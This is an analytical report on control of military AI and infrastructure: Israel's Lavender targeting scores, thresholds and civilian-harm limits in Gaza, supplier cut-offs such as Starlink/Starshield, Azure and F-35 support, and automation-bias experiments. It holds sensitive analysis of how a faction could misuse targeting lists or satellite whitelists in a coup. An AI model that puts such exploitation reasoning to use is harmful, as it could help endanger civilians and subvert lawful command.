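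Lavender was only an auxiliary tool at first. About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that 90% had links to Hamas. The army then authorized officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence against each person. The sources don't identify the official who authorized this.

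The 90% figure means that Lavender was wrong about roughly one in ten of the people it marked, not one in ten of all Gazans. Four sources said it marked about 37,000 people, so a 10% error rate would mean about 3,700 mistakes. If the sample had 300 people, the true number of mistakes could plausibly be anywhere from about 2,500 to 5,000. If the checkers used the same loose definition as the trainers, they would have counted marking a civil defense worker as correct.

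The error rate also applied only to the threshold in use when the staff took the sample. B., a senior officer who used Lavender, told Abraham that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". B. said that the 37,000 was a peak and that the number changed with the definition of a Hamas operative. With a broader definition, the software "started bringing us all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". The IDF denies that a list of people to kill existed.

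B. is the only source who describes lowering the score to add targets on a quiet day. The evidence that staff were under pressure to find more targets is stronger. Five officers told Kingsley that the army encouraged many intelligence officers to propose a certain number of targets each day, and eleven officers and officials said the air force had used up much of its prewar list of vetted targets within days. If B. is right, targeting staff or their immediate superiors could change the threshold from day to day, and no public record shows who approved each change.

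### What lowering a threshold does

Suppose a territory has 30,000 militants and a model scores the whole population. The numbers below are invented, not Lavender's.

| Threshold | People marked | Militants marked | Wrongly marked | Share of marks that are wrong | Militants missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 12,000 |
| 80 | 30,000 | 23,000 | 7,000 | 23% | 7,000 |
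| 70 | 50,000 | 27,000 | 23,000 | 46% | 3,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 makes the list 50% longer but increases the number of people wrongly marked by 250%. Half of the 10,000 new names are mistakes. Errors tend to grow faster than the list because civilians greatly outnumber militants, and people with lower scores are more likely to be civilians.

An officer who had heard that the system was 90% accurate would have no reason to notice the change unless the screen showed the score and the officer knew what it meant. The person who lowered the threshold might look good, since the new list has 5,000 more real militants. The only way to learn that the error rate had more than doubled would be to check another sample.

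The score threshold also affects how many bystanders are at risk, even if the civilian limit stays the same. If a lower threshold lengthens the list from 20,000 to 30,000 people, and the army attacks each of them at home with five other people in the house, the number of bystanders at risk rises from 100,000 to 150,000.

### How the civilian limit changed

Israeli officers used four levels of risk. Level Zero allowed no danger to civilians, and Levels One, Two and Three allowed up to 5, 10 and 20 civilian deaths. Kingsley's investigation traced the main orders:

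| When | Rule |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Often no expected civilian deaths, sometimes up to 5, rarely 10 or more |
| October 7, 2023, 1 p.m. | Mid-ranking officers may risk up to 20 civilians per strike, even to kill the lowest-ranking fighters |
| October 8, 10:50 p.m. | All strikes together may endanger up to 500 civilians a day |
| October 10 | The daily limit ends |
| November 5 | Risking more than 10 civilians to hit a low-ranking militant requires special permission, unless the militant is an immediate threat to Israeli troops |
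| Late January 2024 | Officers need special permission for nearly all strikes that deadly, except against the most senior Hamas commanders |

The New York Times verified these orders with officers who knew their contents, so the evidence for the civilian limit is much better than the evidence for the score threshold. The IDF acknowledged that its rules of engagement changed after October 7 but said its methods remained lawful.

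Twenty-five strikes that each put the maximum of 20 civilians at risk would have used up the daily allowance of 500. Military officials described the allowance as a precaution, but Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the newspaper that mid-ranking officers might have read it as a quota. After it was lifted, officers could approve as many strikes as they believed were legal, and the limit per strike did not cap the total.

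Other sources give similar numbers. Two of Abraham's sources put the limit for a junior militant at 15 and 20. The Israeli human rights organization Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimony, gave The Washington Post a figure of about 15. B. also said that the limit fell to five after the first week and then rose again. No order in Kingsley's account matches that drop. B. may have misremembered, or a subordinate headquarters may have set a stricter limit than the high command required. If a subordinate headquarters did set its own limit, more people could change the number than the orders suggest.

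Four officers told Kingsley that senior generals, or sometimes political leaders, approved strikes on a few Hamas leaders that each endangered more than 100 civilians. Three of them said one of these was the strike on Ibrahim Biari, in which Airwars, a monitoring group, estimated that at least 125 other people died. One of Abraham's sources said the army had accepted about 300 civilian deaths to kill another commander, Ayman Nofal.

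The film *NAZA* revived this dispute in September 2026. Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *הטכנולוגיה שבמוקד סערת נז"א, והטענה המופרכת בסרט* that the IDF firmly rejected the claim that it had approved strikes expected to kill hundreds of people. The article's headline quotes a denial that there was any such thing as 500 deaths in one strike. That denial is compatible with the strikes Kingsley describes, but the IDF's broader denial conflicts with the single-source claim about Nofal.

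Military lawyers had a role in approving both the rules and the targets. A., an officer in a targeting operations room, told Abraham that the army's international law department had never before given such "sweeping approval" for so many expected civilian deaths. The Washington Post reported that before the war, no target entered the target bank until a lawyer and a senior officer had validated it. The lawyers may have held back some strikes, but the investigations contain no clear example.

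### The estimate behind the limit

Applying a limit of 20 requires knowing how many people are in the building. Officers sometimes tapped a target's phone to hear who was nearby, or traced the phones of the building's other residents, which could take more than an hour. They often lacked the time to do this for low-ranking militants. Seventeen soldiers and officials told Kingsley that officers routinely used a simple model instead.

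The model divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with prewar levels. If use in a sector had fallen by three-quarters, the model counted three-quarters of the people in each building as having left. The estimate for a house with 16 prewar residents would then be four people.

In November 2023 the IDF hit a house in a largely empty part of Gaza City, where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. The IDF said it was targeting a tunnel. Two surviving brothers said relatives had moved in and 52 people were there, at least 42 of whom died. An estimate of four would have met a limit of 5, 10 or 20, but the real number was far above all three.

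The Washington Post describes a version of the model that, according to a soldier, showed a green light if a building's estimated occupancy was 25% or less. The case could then go to a commander. A percentage is a strange measure to use here, because a building that normally holds 200 people would get a green light with 50 still inside. It isn't clear who chose 25%, but whoever did affected which buildings commanders considered.

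Starting in November, senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned the IDF that the model was badly inaccurate. Analysts in the Israeli Air Force urged colleagues to use drones more often to look for civilians. According to internal assessments, little or nothing changed for at least several weeks. The air force was supposed to recheck the estimates but didn't always.

Eleven officers told Kingsley that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike afterward. So the generals could change what their forces did by setting a limit of 20, but they had little information about whether the forces were staying within it.

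### The military's account of its checks

The IDF gave its fullest public answer in a statement to the Guardian in April 2024. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The IDF said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's own further restrictions.

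The IDF also said in the statement that officers assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike individually, not by category, using several methods and sources. It said that commanders use the information available before a strike to judge whether the harm would be proportionate, and that the IDF doesn't strike if they expect the harm to be excessive. The IDF said that it considers civilians when choosing munitions and that the clear majority are precision-guided. It rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

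The IDF has kept to this position. It told The New York Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied solely on Lavender, and told The Washington Post that its tools had reduced civilian harm and made human decisions more accurate. Responding to *NAZA*, it again said that highly trained people make targeting decisions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*.

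Parts of the two accounts are compatible. Lavender could be a database that also contains scores, and Kingsley also describes it as a database of suspected militants. Headquarters could have required independent checks that busy units skipped. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) observes that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale.

The IDF's denial that it tries to predict who is a terrorist is harder to accept. Three people familiar with the systems told The Washington Post that Lavender scores people on how likely they are to belong to a militant group. Col. Yoav described such a tool in a lecture before the war, and his slides support this. The lecture is stronger evidence than an anonymous interview because he ran the center that worked on such tools and was not trying to expose wrongdoing.

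The accounts also differ on how carefully analysts checked targets. B. told Abraham that checking each junior militant took about 20 seconds, just long enough to confirm that the target was a man. Permission to bomb then depended on a separate review of civilian harm, so the whole process took longer than 20 seconds. The Washington Post reports that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours.

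These figures may describe different units or weeks. At least eight officers told Kingsley that the amount of checking varied by unit. Some officers confirmed a person as a militant only after hearing them talk about their role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The Washington Post reported that the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction and cut this to one at the start of the war. Some poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza Division used none.

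All three investigations found units that did little or no independent checking. Sources in two of the investigations said that at times the only check was whether the target was male. The 20-second figure comes from one officer, and there is no reliable average.

Lack of time may not fully explain such short reviews. B. checked "dozens" of people a day, and 50 checks of 20 seconds each take only about 17 minutes. Another intelligence source told Abraham that junior militants weren't worth the manpower. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts such brief checking when a superior trusts the recommendations. But confirming that a target is male can't reveal whether he was marked by mistake.

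Senior commanders' intelligence reports didn't distinguish between findings from algorithms and findings from human sources, according to a former senior official quoted by The Washington Post. A general who wanted stricter checks on software's recommendations might not have known which recommendations came from software.

### Who controlled which choice

Pressure for more targets came from the top of the government as well as from inside the army. Anadolu Agency's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026) summarizes *+972*'s latest investigation, which describes a cabinet meeting 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported strikes on 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there hadn't been 5,000. When Halevi replied that these were the approved targets, Netanyahu said he didn't care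 about targets and told him to flatten buildings. The IDF announced on the war's 35th day that it had struck 15,000 targets, an average of more than 400 a day.

Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. The evidence that commanders wanted volume is strong, but it is harder to establish whether they intended to use the software to disguise an unlawful policy.

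| Choice | Who made it | How often it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the lowest-ranking fighters | The high command | On the first day of the war, with tighter rules later |
| Set the civilian limit | The high command; senior generals or politicians approved the largest exceptions | At least three times in four months |
| Decide whom to use as examples of militants | Unit 8200's data scientists | Unclear |
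| Set the score threshold | Intelligence officers, rank unclear | Perhaps from day to day |
| Accept Lavender's marks without independent evidence | The army, about two weeks into the war; some units were stricter | Varied by unit |
| Put a person into home tracking | Targeting officers, some of them fairly junior | Whenever the pace of attacks fell |
| Approve an ordinary strike | Mid-ranking officers, with senior approval near schools and clinics | For each strike |
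| Choose the bomb | The air force and targeting staff, within limits set by shortages | As stocks ran down |

Senior commanders made the choices with the widest effects, including the order to pursue low-ranking fighters. Lavender made that order practical to carry out, because the army hadn't routinely tracked junior militants before the war and had too few analysts to investigate tens of thousands of them. But the software didn't cause the change in policy, since the order came about two weeks before the reported decision to adopt Lavender's lists automatically.

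Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak argue in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about their analysis of Lavender, that the system violates international humanitarian law. They emphasize its design, and data scientists did use civil defense workers as examples of militants. But even with a better model, an order would still have let officers risk 20 civilians to kill one junior fighter.

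The officers who had only seconds to review each name had formal authority but little effective control over which people Lavender marked. They could refuse to approve a name, but the evidence they checked gave them hardly any reason to. Other junior officers had much more control. One told Abraham of adding about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system "totally of my own accord" because the number of attacks had fallen. The officer could put those people's families at greater risk without changing a model or a threshold.

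It isn't clear how long this system operated at full scale. E., one of Abraham's sources, said the army stopped mass bombing of junior militants after the first week or two, to save bombs. Other sources said the army only authorized automatic use of Lavender after about two weeks and expanded the tracking list even later. Abraham's sources agreed that by April 2024 the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for attacks on homes, partly because of American pressure.

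The high command could also take authority back. In August 2026, the IDF began requiring its chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, to personally approve every targeted killing in Gaza, according to The Yeshiva World's *TIGHTER CONTROLS*, which cites Army Radio. Until that week, a less senior commander could also give approval. Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Even armed terrorists require approval before troops engage* that troops may still act against immediate threats. One general can't closely examine hundreds of names a day, so the rule limits how many people the army can attack this way.

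A faction could have misused the wartime system without the high command's help. In a unit that accepted Lavender's marks and checked only for a male voice, someone who could add a man's name and phone number to the list might have had him bombed at home. The approving officer and the pilot would have thought it was an ordinary strike. The army often didn't check afterward whom it had killed in strikes on junior militants, so it might never have discovered the substitution.

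## What happened when suppliers restricted weapons, networks or data

Unit 8200 built Lavender itself, but it kept a huge archive of intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and in September 2025 Microsoft cut off some of the services the unit was using. Cut-offs like this are natural experiments that show who can actually block a force and how well the army copes, whereas a contract only describes what a supplier might do.

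How quickly a cut-off hurts depends on what the supplier withholds. The times below are rough estimates.

| What the supplier controls | When a cut-off takes effect | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite link | At once, for anything using the link | Switch to radio relays or other satellites; use drones that can finish an attack without a link |
| Missile warnings and other live intelligence | Within minutes or hours | Rely on its own sensors; ask other allies |
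| Satellite images | Within days for vehicles, much later for bridges and buildings | Buy images elsewhere |
| Cloud account | At once, unless the supplier gives notice | Keep copies; move to another provider |
| Software updates and mission data | Over weeks or months, as the enemy changes its equipment | Keep using the old version; build its own, if the supplier allows it |
| Spare parts | Over weeks or months, as parts wear out | Stockpile parts; strip other aircraft |
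| Legal access to stored data | Nothing stops working, so the user may not notice | Hold the encryption keys; avoid suppliers under foreign law |

A coup may succeed or fail within days, so satellite links, live intelligence and cloud accounts matter much more to a faction than spare parts do.

### Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine

Elon Musk's company SpaceX runs Starlink, a satellite network that provides internet through small portable terminals. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) reports that Ukraine had about 200,000 terminals by the fall of 2025. One artilleryman said that with live drone video over Starlink, a crew could start observing a target and open fire within three to five minutes. Without it, the crew has to rely on coordinates from someone else, which is slower and less accurate.

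The first known cut-off came in September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Three people told Reuters that Elon Musk had instructed a senior engineer to turn off Starlink coverage in the Kherson region (Mishchenko, 2025, *Musk switched off Starlink during Ukrainian counteroffensive in Kherson Oblast in 2022*). Engineers in California deactivated at least 100 terminals, according to Brovko's *Elon Musk ordered Starlink to be turned off*. Drones and artillery lost their connections, which disrupted a plan to surround Russian troops in the town of Beryslav. Ukraine later retook the town. Musk reportedly feared nuclear escalation. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, according to Particle.news' *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*. If Reuters' sources are right, an executive with no formal authority over any army held up part of an offensive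 by ordering the shutdown.

In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company was restricting Ukraine's use of Starlink for controlling attack drones. SpaceX offers a military version, Starshield, under contracts with governments, mainly the US government. By the end of 2024 the Pentagon had contracted to connect 3,000 terminals in Ukraine to Starshield. Formally, this moved decisions about Ukraine's military use from SpaceX to the US government.

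Russia also used Starlink, and began guiding drones with it on a large scale in December 2025, according to Khimich (2026), *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis*. In January 2026 one of these drones circled over Kyiv for several hours. Ukraine responded with speed limits and a whitelist, and since February 2 only listed terminals have worked in Ukraine. Ukraine decides which terminals to list and SpaceX blocks the rest, so neither can run the system alone. The ministry updated the list once a day at first and reported that Russian terminals had stopped working, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Внесені в «білий список» Starlink працюють, а термінали росіян*. But the block depended on the accuracy of Ukraine's list, and a Russian agent later managed to register more than 1,000 terminals.

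### The speed cap of October 2026

Ukrainian drones using Starshield could still fly fast after the speed limits began, but on October 14, 2026, they started losing their connections above 160 kilometers per hour. The next day the cutoff fell to between 60 and 80, and a day later it rose again, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). Kuragina reports that the restrictions ended on October 24 and that President Volodymyr Zelensky announced their return on November 12. A senior member of the Ukrainian military told Myronyshena that by late November the restrictions applied only over Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine (*Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*, 2026).

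On the first day, the number of recorded hits on Russian equipment was 71% below the previous month's average. One day of data could exaggerate the effect, since bad weather or missing videos can also lower the count. But operators' accounts are consistent with the drop. One commander said his unit lost more than $1 million worth of drones on the first night. The cap also weakened Ukraine's air defenses. Zelensky said in Cook's *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (2026) that interceptor drones lost contact with their operators before they were fast enough to catch Russia's jet-powered attack drones.

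Nobody has admitted ordering the cap on Ukraine's Starshield service. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that a message from inside the White House had reached Defense Department leaders (The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, 2026). A senior official denied that President Trump had made such a request, and the White House cited a "technical malfunction" (h.ua, *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say*, 2026). Defense Secretary Hegseth said that Washington had given no such order and that the provider could make these decisions under its terms of service (h.ua, *Обмеження швидкості Starshield порушило роботу українських дронів та зв'язку на фронті*, 2026). Musk said it was up to the US government. In November, SpaceX told Kyiv there were no restrictions, only a technical problem. On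 December 2, Vivdych's *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (2026) reported that NATO couldn't tell who was responsible.

A deliberate decision seems more likely than a fault. SpaceX can set different rules for different areas, so someone could have entered the wrong setting by accident, but an accident would probably not have lasted for weeks after Ukraine complained. Alternatively, somebody may have removed the Ukrainian drones' Starshield status, which would have exposed them to the speed limits meant for Russia. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on October 17 that Ukraine's terminals didn't have access to Starshield at the time, which fits this explanation.

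The dispute left it unclear whom Ukraine had to persuade. Its officials negotiated with SpaceX, the Pentagon and the rest of the US government, but as of October 17 nobody had officially told them the reason for the cap. If Reuters' account is correct, someone in the White House restricted an allied army's drones by sending a message, possibly without the president's knowledge.

Ukraine's pilots adapted by testing how fast they could fly before losing the signal. Kuragina writes that no existing service can fully replace Starshield and that building an independent network would take years. Russia is trying to build one anyway, according to *Russia is building Starlink no foreign company can switch off* (Katola, 2026). For Ukraine, the more realistic option is to combine several kinds of link with drones that can navigate and attack by themselves. A foreign supplier can't stop such a drone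 by cutting its link, but its own commander can't call it back after the link is lost.

### Intelligence and satellite images

In early March 2025, the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine. *U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine Suspension and Restoration* (Okrainec, 2025) describes the pause as apparent pressure on Zelensky to accept a ceasefire. Washington resumed sharing on March 11, after Ukraine agreed to a 30-day ceasefire.

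The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which also makes computer-vision models for Maven, suspended Ukraine's access to its main portal for commercial satellite images. It cited the administration's directive, according to Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025). Euromaidan Press reported in *Maxar confirms US government blocked Ukrainian access to satellite data* (2025) that Ukrainian users learned an "administrative request" had blocked their accounts. The satellite company Maxar said the decision was made by the US government, which had bought the images and could decide who saw them.

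Several companies said the government hadn't stopped them from photographing Ukraine, so Ukraine could still look for another seller or ask an ally for images. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian military operations hampered as US cuts critical intelligence sharing*, officials said the United States was still sharing information Ukraine needed to defend itself, and Starlink stayed on. The pause in American intelligence sharing was too short and selective to show how Ukraine would fare without it. It does show that an order from Washington could cut off a source of targeting data almost at once, without anyone accessing a Ukrainian computer.

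The events of October 2026 are less clear. Zelensky said Ukraine had received no warning of ballistic missiles heading for Kyiv. Trump denied having stopped intelligence sharing (PBS News, *Ukraine had no intelligence from partners about missiles headed to Kyiv*, 2026). Other Ukrainian officials said that allies had missed launches before (DeCamp, *Zelensky Says Ukraine’s Backers Didn’t Provide Early Warning on Russian Missile Launch*, 2026), and Rubio blamed a software problem in Ukraine's warning system (Katola, *Kyiv gets no warning of the first of two Russian ballistic waves*, 2026). Zelensky said the warnings were back after about a week (Murdoch, *US restores ballistic missile warnings to Ukraine*, 2026).

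Reports that Washington had privately threatened to withhold such warnings make a deliberate cut-off plausible but don't prove that one happened. When a warning doesn't arrive, Kyiv can't tell whether an ally withheld it or the ally's sensors missed the threat. A supplier can therefore deny cutting off live intelligence more easily than closing an account.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that the Israeli military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store phone calls intercepted through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft began a review and announced on September 25 that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft kept providing cybersecurity services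 to Israel.

Smith said Microsoft had examined its own business records, including financial statements and emails, rather than the ministry's data. Those records showed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. Smith also acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft couldn't access because of its privacy commitments. Microsoft could therefore stop the service, but it had promised not to look at the data that would have shown whether it should.

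Microsoft's cut-off came seven weeks after the Guardian's report, too late to stop Unit 8200 from moving its archive. The unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the report. It planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. If Microsoft had closed the account without warning in August, the unit might have lost the archive, or at least lost access to it for much longer.

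SC Media's *Microsoft cuts services to Israeli military unit* summarizes Associated Press reporting that Israel's military had also used Azure to translate communications and support AI systems linked to airstrikes. There is no public evidence that losing the services stopped or changed any strikes. Still, Microsoft could switch off the service because it hosted it, whereas Anthropic couldn't switch off Claude Gov.

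### The F-35's mission data and spare parts

The suspension of aid to Ukraine in March 2025 revived a rumor that the United States could remotely disable other countries' F-35 fighters. "There is no kill switch," the Pentagon's F-35 program office said that month, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Belgium's chief of defense said he had no indication that the United States could do this, and the Swiss defense ministry said outsiders couldn't block the jets electronically.

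No public evidence contradicts the denials, but they address only a narrow claim. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* explains that the United States could ground a foreign fleet over time by ending its support. An F-35 needs *mission data files*, which include information about enemy radars and air defenses, to recognize threats and plan a route on which radars are least likely to detect it. A jet with an old file can still fly, but it may not recognize a missile battery that uses a new signal.

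A US Air Force unit helps many foreign buyers program and test their mission data files, and US policy bars those countries from running independent tests outside the continental United States. In 2009, the United States refused Britain's request for its own reprogramming laboratory, according to the defense journalist Bill Sweetman. Mission data also pass through the logistics network that handles maintenance and spare parts, so a country expelled from the program would lose both the data and that support.

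Spare parts would run out more gradually. An air force that was cut off could use its stocks and take parts from grounded jets, but it couldn't repair many of the sealed electronic units itself. Lockheed Martin, the main manufacturer, also holds data rights that limit what work others may do. Even the US military struggles to get enough parts.

Under an exceptional deal, Israel can fly its F-35s outside the shared logistics network, install its own software and carry out major maintenance without help, but it still needs parts from abroad. The United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 program in 2019 for buying Russian air-defense missiles, and Turkey never received jets it had already paid for. Because this happened before delivery, it shows that Washington is willing to exclude an ally, but not how long a working fleet would last after a cut-off.

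Abandoning F-35 customers would also hurt the United States, because allied companies make some of the jet's parts and other buyers would have reason to leave. Canada and Portugal were already reconsidering their plans in March 2025, according to Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Denies the F-35 Has a Kill Switch*. But Justin Bronk of RUSI, a British defense think tank, estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35.

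### Military data on foreign platforms

A foreign supplier might also be able to read an army's data without interrupting service. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, requires American cloud and communications providers to hand over data they control in response to a valid legal order. This applies even if the data are stored abroad, so an American company that can open files on a server in Frankfurt can be ordered to hand them over.

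The customer can reduce this risk by running the software on its own servers and holding the encryption keys. But an analysis platform has to decrypt data to use it, so a support engineer with broad access might still see the data. Palantir denies that it can secretly access its customers' data. An independent audit of its staff's accounts and connections would be better evidence than its denial or its American ownership.

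European governments have reached different conclusions about Palantir. The Swiss army report that raised the possibility of access to sensitive data also advised the army to consider alternatives to the company. NATO bought its own version of MSS in 2025, and Britain's defense ministry announced a partnership with Palantir later that year. Germany's armed forces have surveyed offers from 30 companies and plan to introduce an alternative in 2027, according to *Bundeswehr plant 2027 Einführung von Palantir-Alternative* (2026).

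In July 2026, President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz signed a declaration on a "European sovereign digital backbone" for defense, starting with a French system called Arcadia, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival to Palantir*. Some government and military officials say no European product matches Palantir's scale and operational experience, according to The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*. Palantir's Alex Karp made the argument more harshly in November, when he accused European officials of recklessness for turning away from American technology, according to Oren (2026) in *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty*. Karp has an obvious commercial interest, but a government that drops working software before it has a replacement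 does lose capability.

### Blocking a force and directing it

No supplier commanded another country's weapons in these cases. SpaceX's satellites carried Ukrainian pilots' instructions, but nobody has shown that SpaceX or Washington sent instructions of their own. Microsoft didn't choose Israel's targets, and nothing in the F-35 denials or the evidence behind them suggests that an American official could fly a Belgian jet remotely.

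Selective blocking can still influence where a force fights. A speed cap that applies only over occupied territory makes strikes there harder than operations elsewhere. A supplier state can also influence where its customer fights by approving use in some areas and refusing it in others. Zelensky said Ukraine had sought Trump's approval to use Starlink over Russia itself, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*.

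A supplier that can only restrict a service has to bargain for what it wants, and the result depends on how badly the user needs the service. Washington had been pressing Kyiv to stop hitting Russian oil refineries, but Ukraine resumed those strikes on October 15, the day after the speed cap began. Drones flying deep into Russia probably depended less on Starshield than those attacking occupied territory. In March 2025, by contrast, Ukraine accepted a ceasefire within about a week of losing American intelligence and military aid.

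To direct a foreign force, a supplier would need to do more than restrict its weapons, networks or data. It would need, for example, credentials for the force's drones or an update that changed how they choose targets. False mission data might mislead an F-35 pilot about where enemy radars are. A supplier with that much access to another country's software could plausibly try this, but none of these cases is an example.

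### Helping or stopping a faction abroad

A foreign supplier could help a government against a mutinous unit if it could tell that unit's equipment from everyone else's. Starlink allows this in principle, since engineers reportedly turned off about 100 terminals in 2022 and the whitelist covers terminals individually. Ukraine could ask SpaceX to remove a rebel brigade's terminals from the whitelist. This would most affect drone units far from their targets, while infantry surrounding a parliament could use ordinary radios and telephones.

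The supplier could use the same ability to help the faction by cutting off the forces that might defend the government. It might also withhold satellite images or a missile warning from the president's staff while still sending them to the plotters. Few people abroad would need to cooperate. According to Reuters' sources, Musk and some engineers were enough in 2022, and a message from the White House to the Pentagon was enough in 2026. A faction with an ally abroad who could order such restrictions would have less need to recruit its own army's network administrators. Loyal units would quickly notice a dropped connection, but they might lose hours working out whether it was sabotage or a fault.

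A faction that controlled the office compiling the whitelist might not need the supplier's knowing help. It could remove loyal brigades' terminals and describe the change as a routine security measure, and SpaceX would block them like any other unlisted terminals. Starshield may have separate procedures that would stop this. For ordinary terminals, a supplier could require a second ministry to approve any large removal, but this would also slow the response to a real Russian intrusion.

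Slower means of pressure, such as withholding deliveries, are unlikely to decide a coup. Egypt's army removed President Mohamed Morsi in July 2013, and the United States halted a delivery of four F-16s later that month. In October it extended the suspension to other major weapons, including tank kits and Harpoon missiles. It lifted the hold on the jets, tank kits and missiles in 2015, when the general who had led the takeover was president. Egypt's army already had enough equipment to hold the capital, so withholding more couldn't reverse the coup.

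Countries that want protection from foreign cut-offs have good reason to seek terms like those in Israel's F-35 deal or to build their own networks, but they would also lose a foreign veto that might stop a domestic faction from using those weapons or networks.

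## What experiments show about people who review machine recommendations

A country that can run its weapons without foreign suppliers has to rely more on its own officers to stop those weapons from being misused. Wartime records rarely show whether those officers would reject a bad recommendation, but experimenters can deliberately give people wrong advice and count how often they follow it.

*Automation bias* means accepting a machine's advice more readily than its reliability justifies. It can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). *Algorithm aversion* means rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. Both can be deadly. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot air-defense missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute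 them partly to errors in the automated system and partly to an established practice of defaulting to its automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

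Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. An adviser then recommended an answer, and the person could keep their first answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, how well tested it was, and whether its recommendation was right.

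People changed their answers after 23% of recommendations. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that when the advice came from an AI, the rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for people with somewhat more, and 16% for people with the most. They attribute the peak to overconfidence, because a little knowledge can make people trust AI before they learn its limits. The 16% is less certain than the other figures, since three-quarters of respondents scored below 0.32 on a background scale from 0 to 1.

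Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, however. The advice was right about half the time, and respondents got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so they had little accuracy to lose by following the machine.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. To isolate mistakes, they looked at easier rounds in which the AI was wrong and people could see enough of the aircraft to know it. After adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and views of AI, they estimate that cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4–12.1%) and the comparison group 18.2% (15.0–21.3%).

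They also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials. That figure probably includes many cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, so it may not show strong algorithm aversion. Taken literally, it would mean that cadets turned down nearly nine-tenths of the AI's correct advice, because the AI was right in only about half of the trials.

Whether the adviser was a human or a machine made little difference to the cadets. They switched their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, although in the experiment this description was unrelated to whether its answers were right. Trusting a well-tested system is sensible if the tests are honest, but it gives the office that certifies the software some influence over reviewers.

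### Simulated strikes and mammograms

People deferred much more in the experiment reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The 135 participants saw a rapid series of eight images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants had to identify the mark from memory, listen to a robot's opinion, answer again, and decide whether to fire a missile.

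The robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time and their decision about the missile 62% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. Those who kept their answers had initially been more confident, at 66 out of 100, than those who changed them, at 49. The task resembles a hurried review in which the officer has only a vague impression to compare with the software's answer, though Holbrook and colleagues didn't intend it to imitate real targeting.

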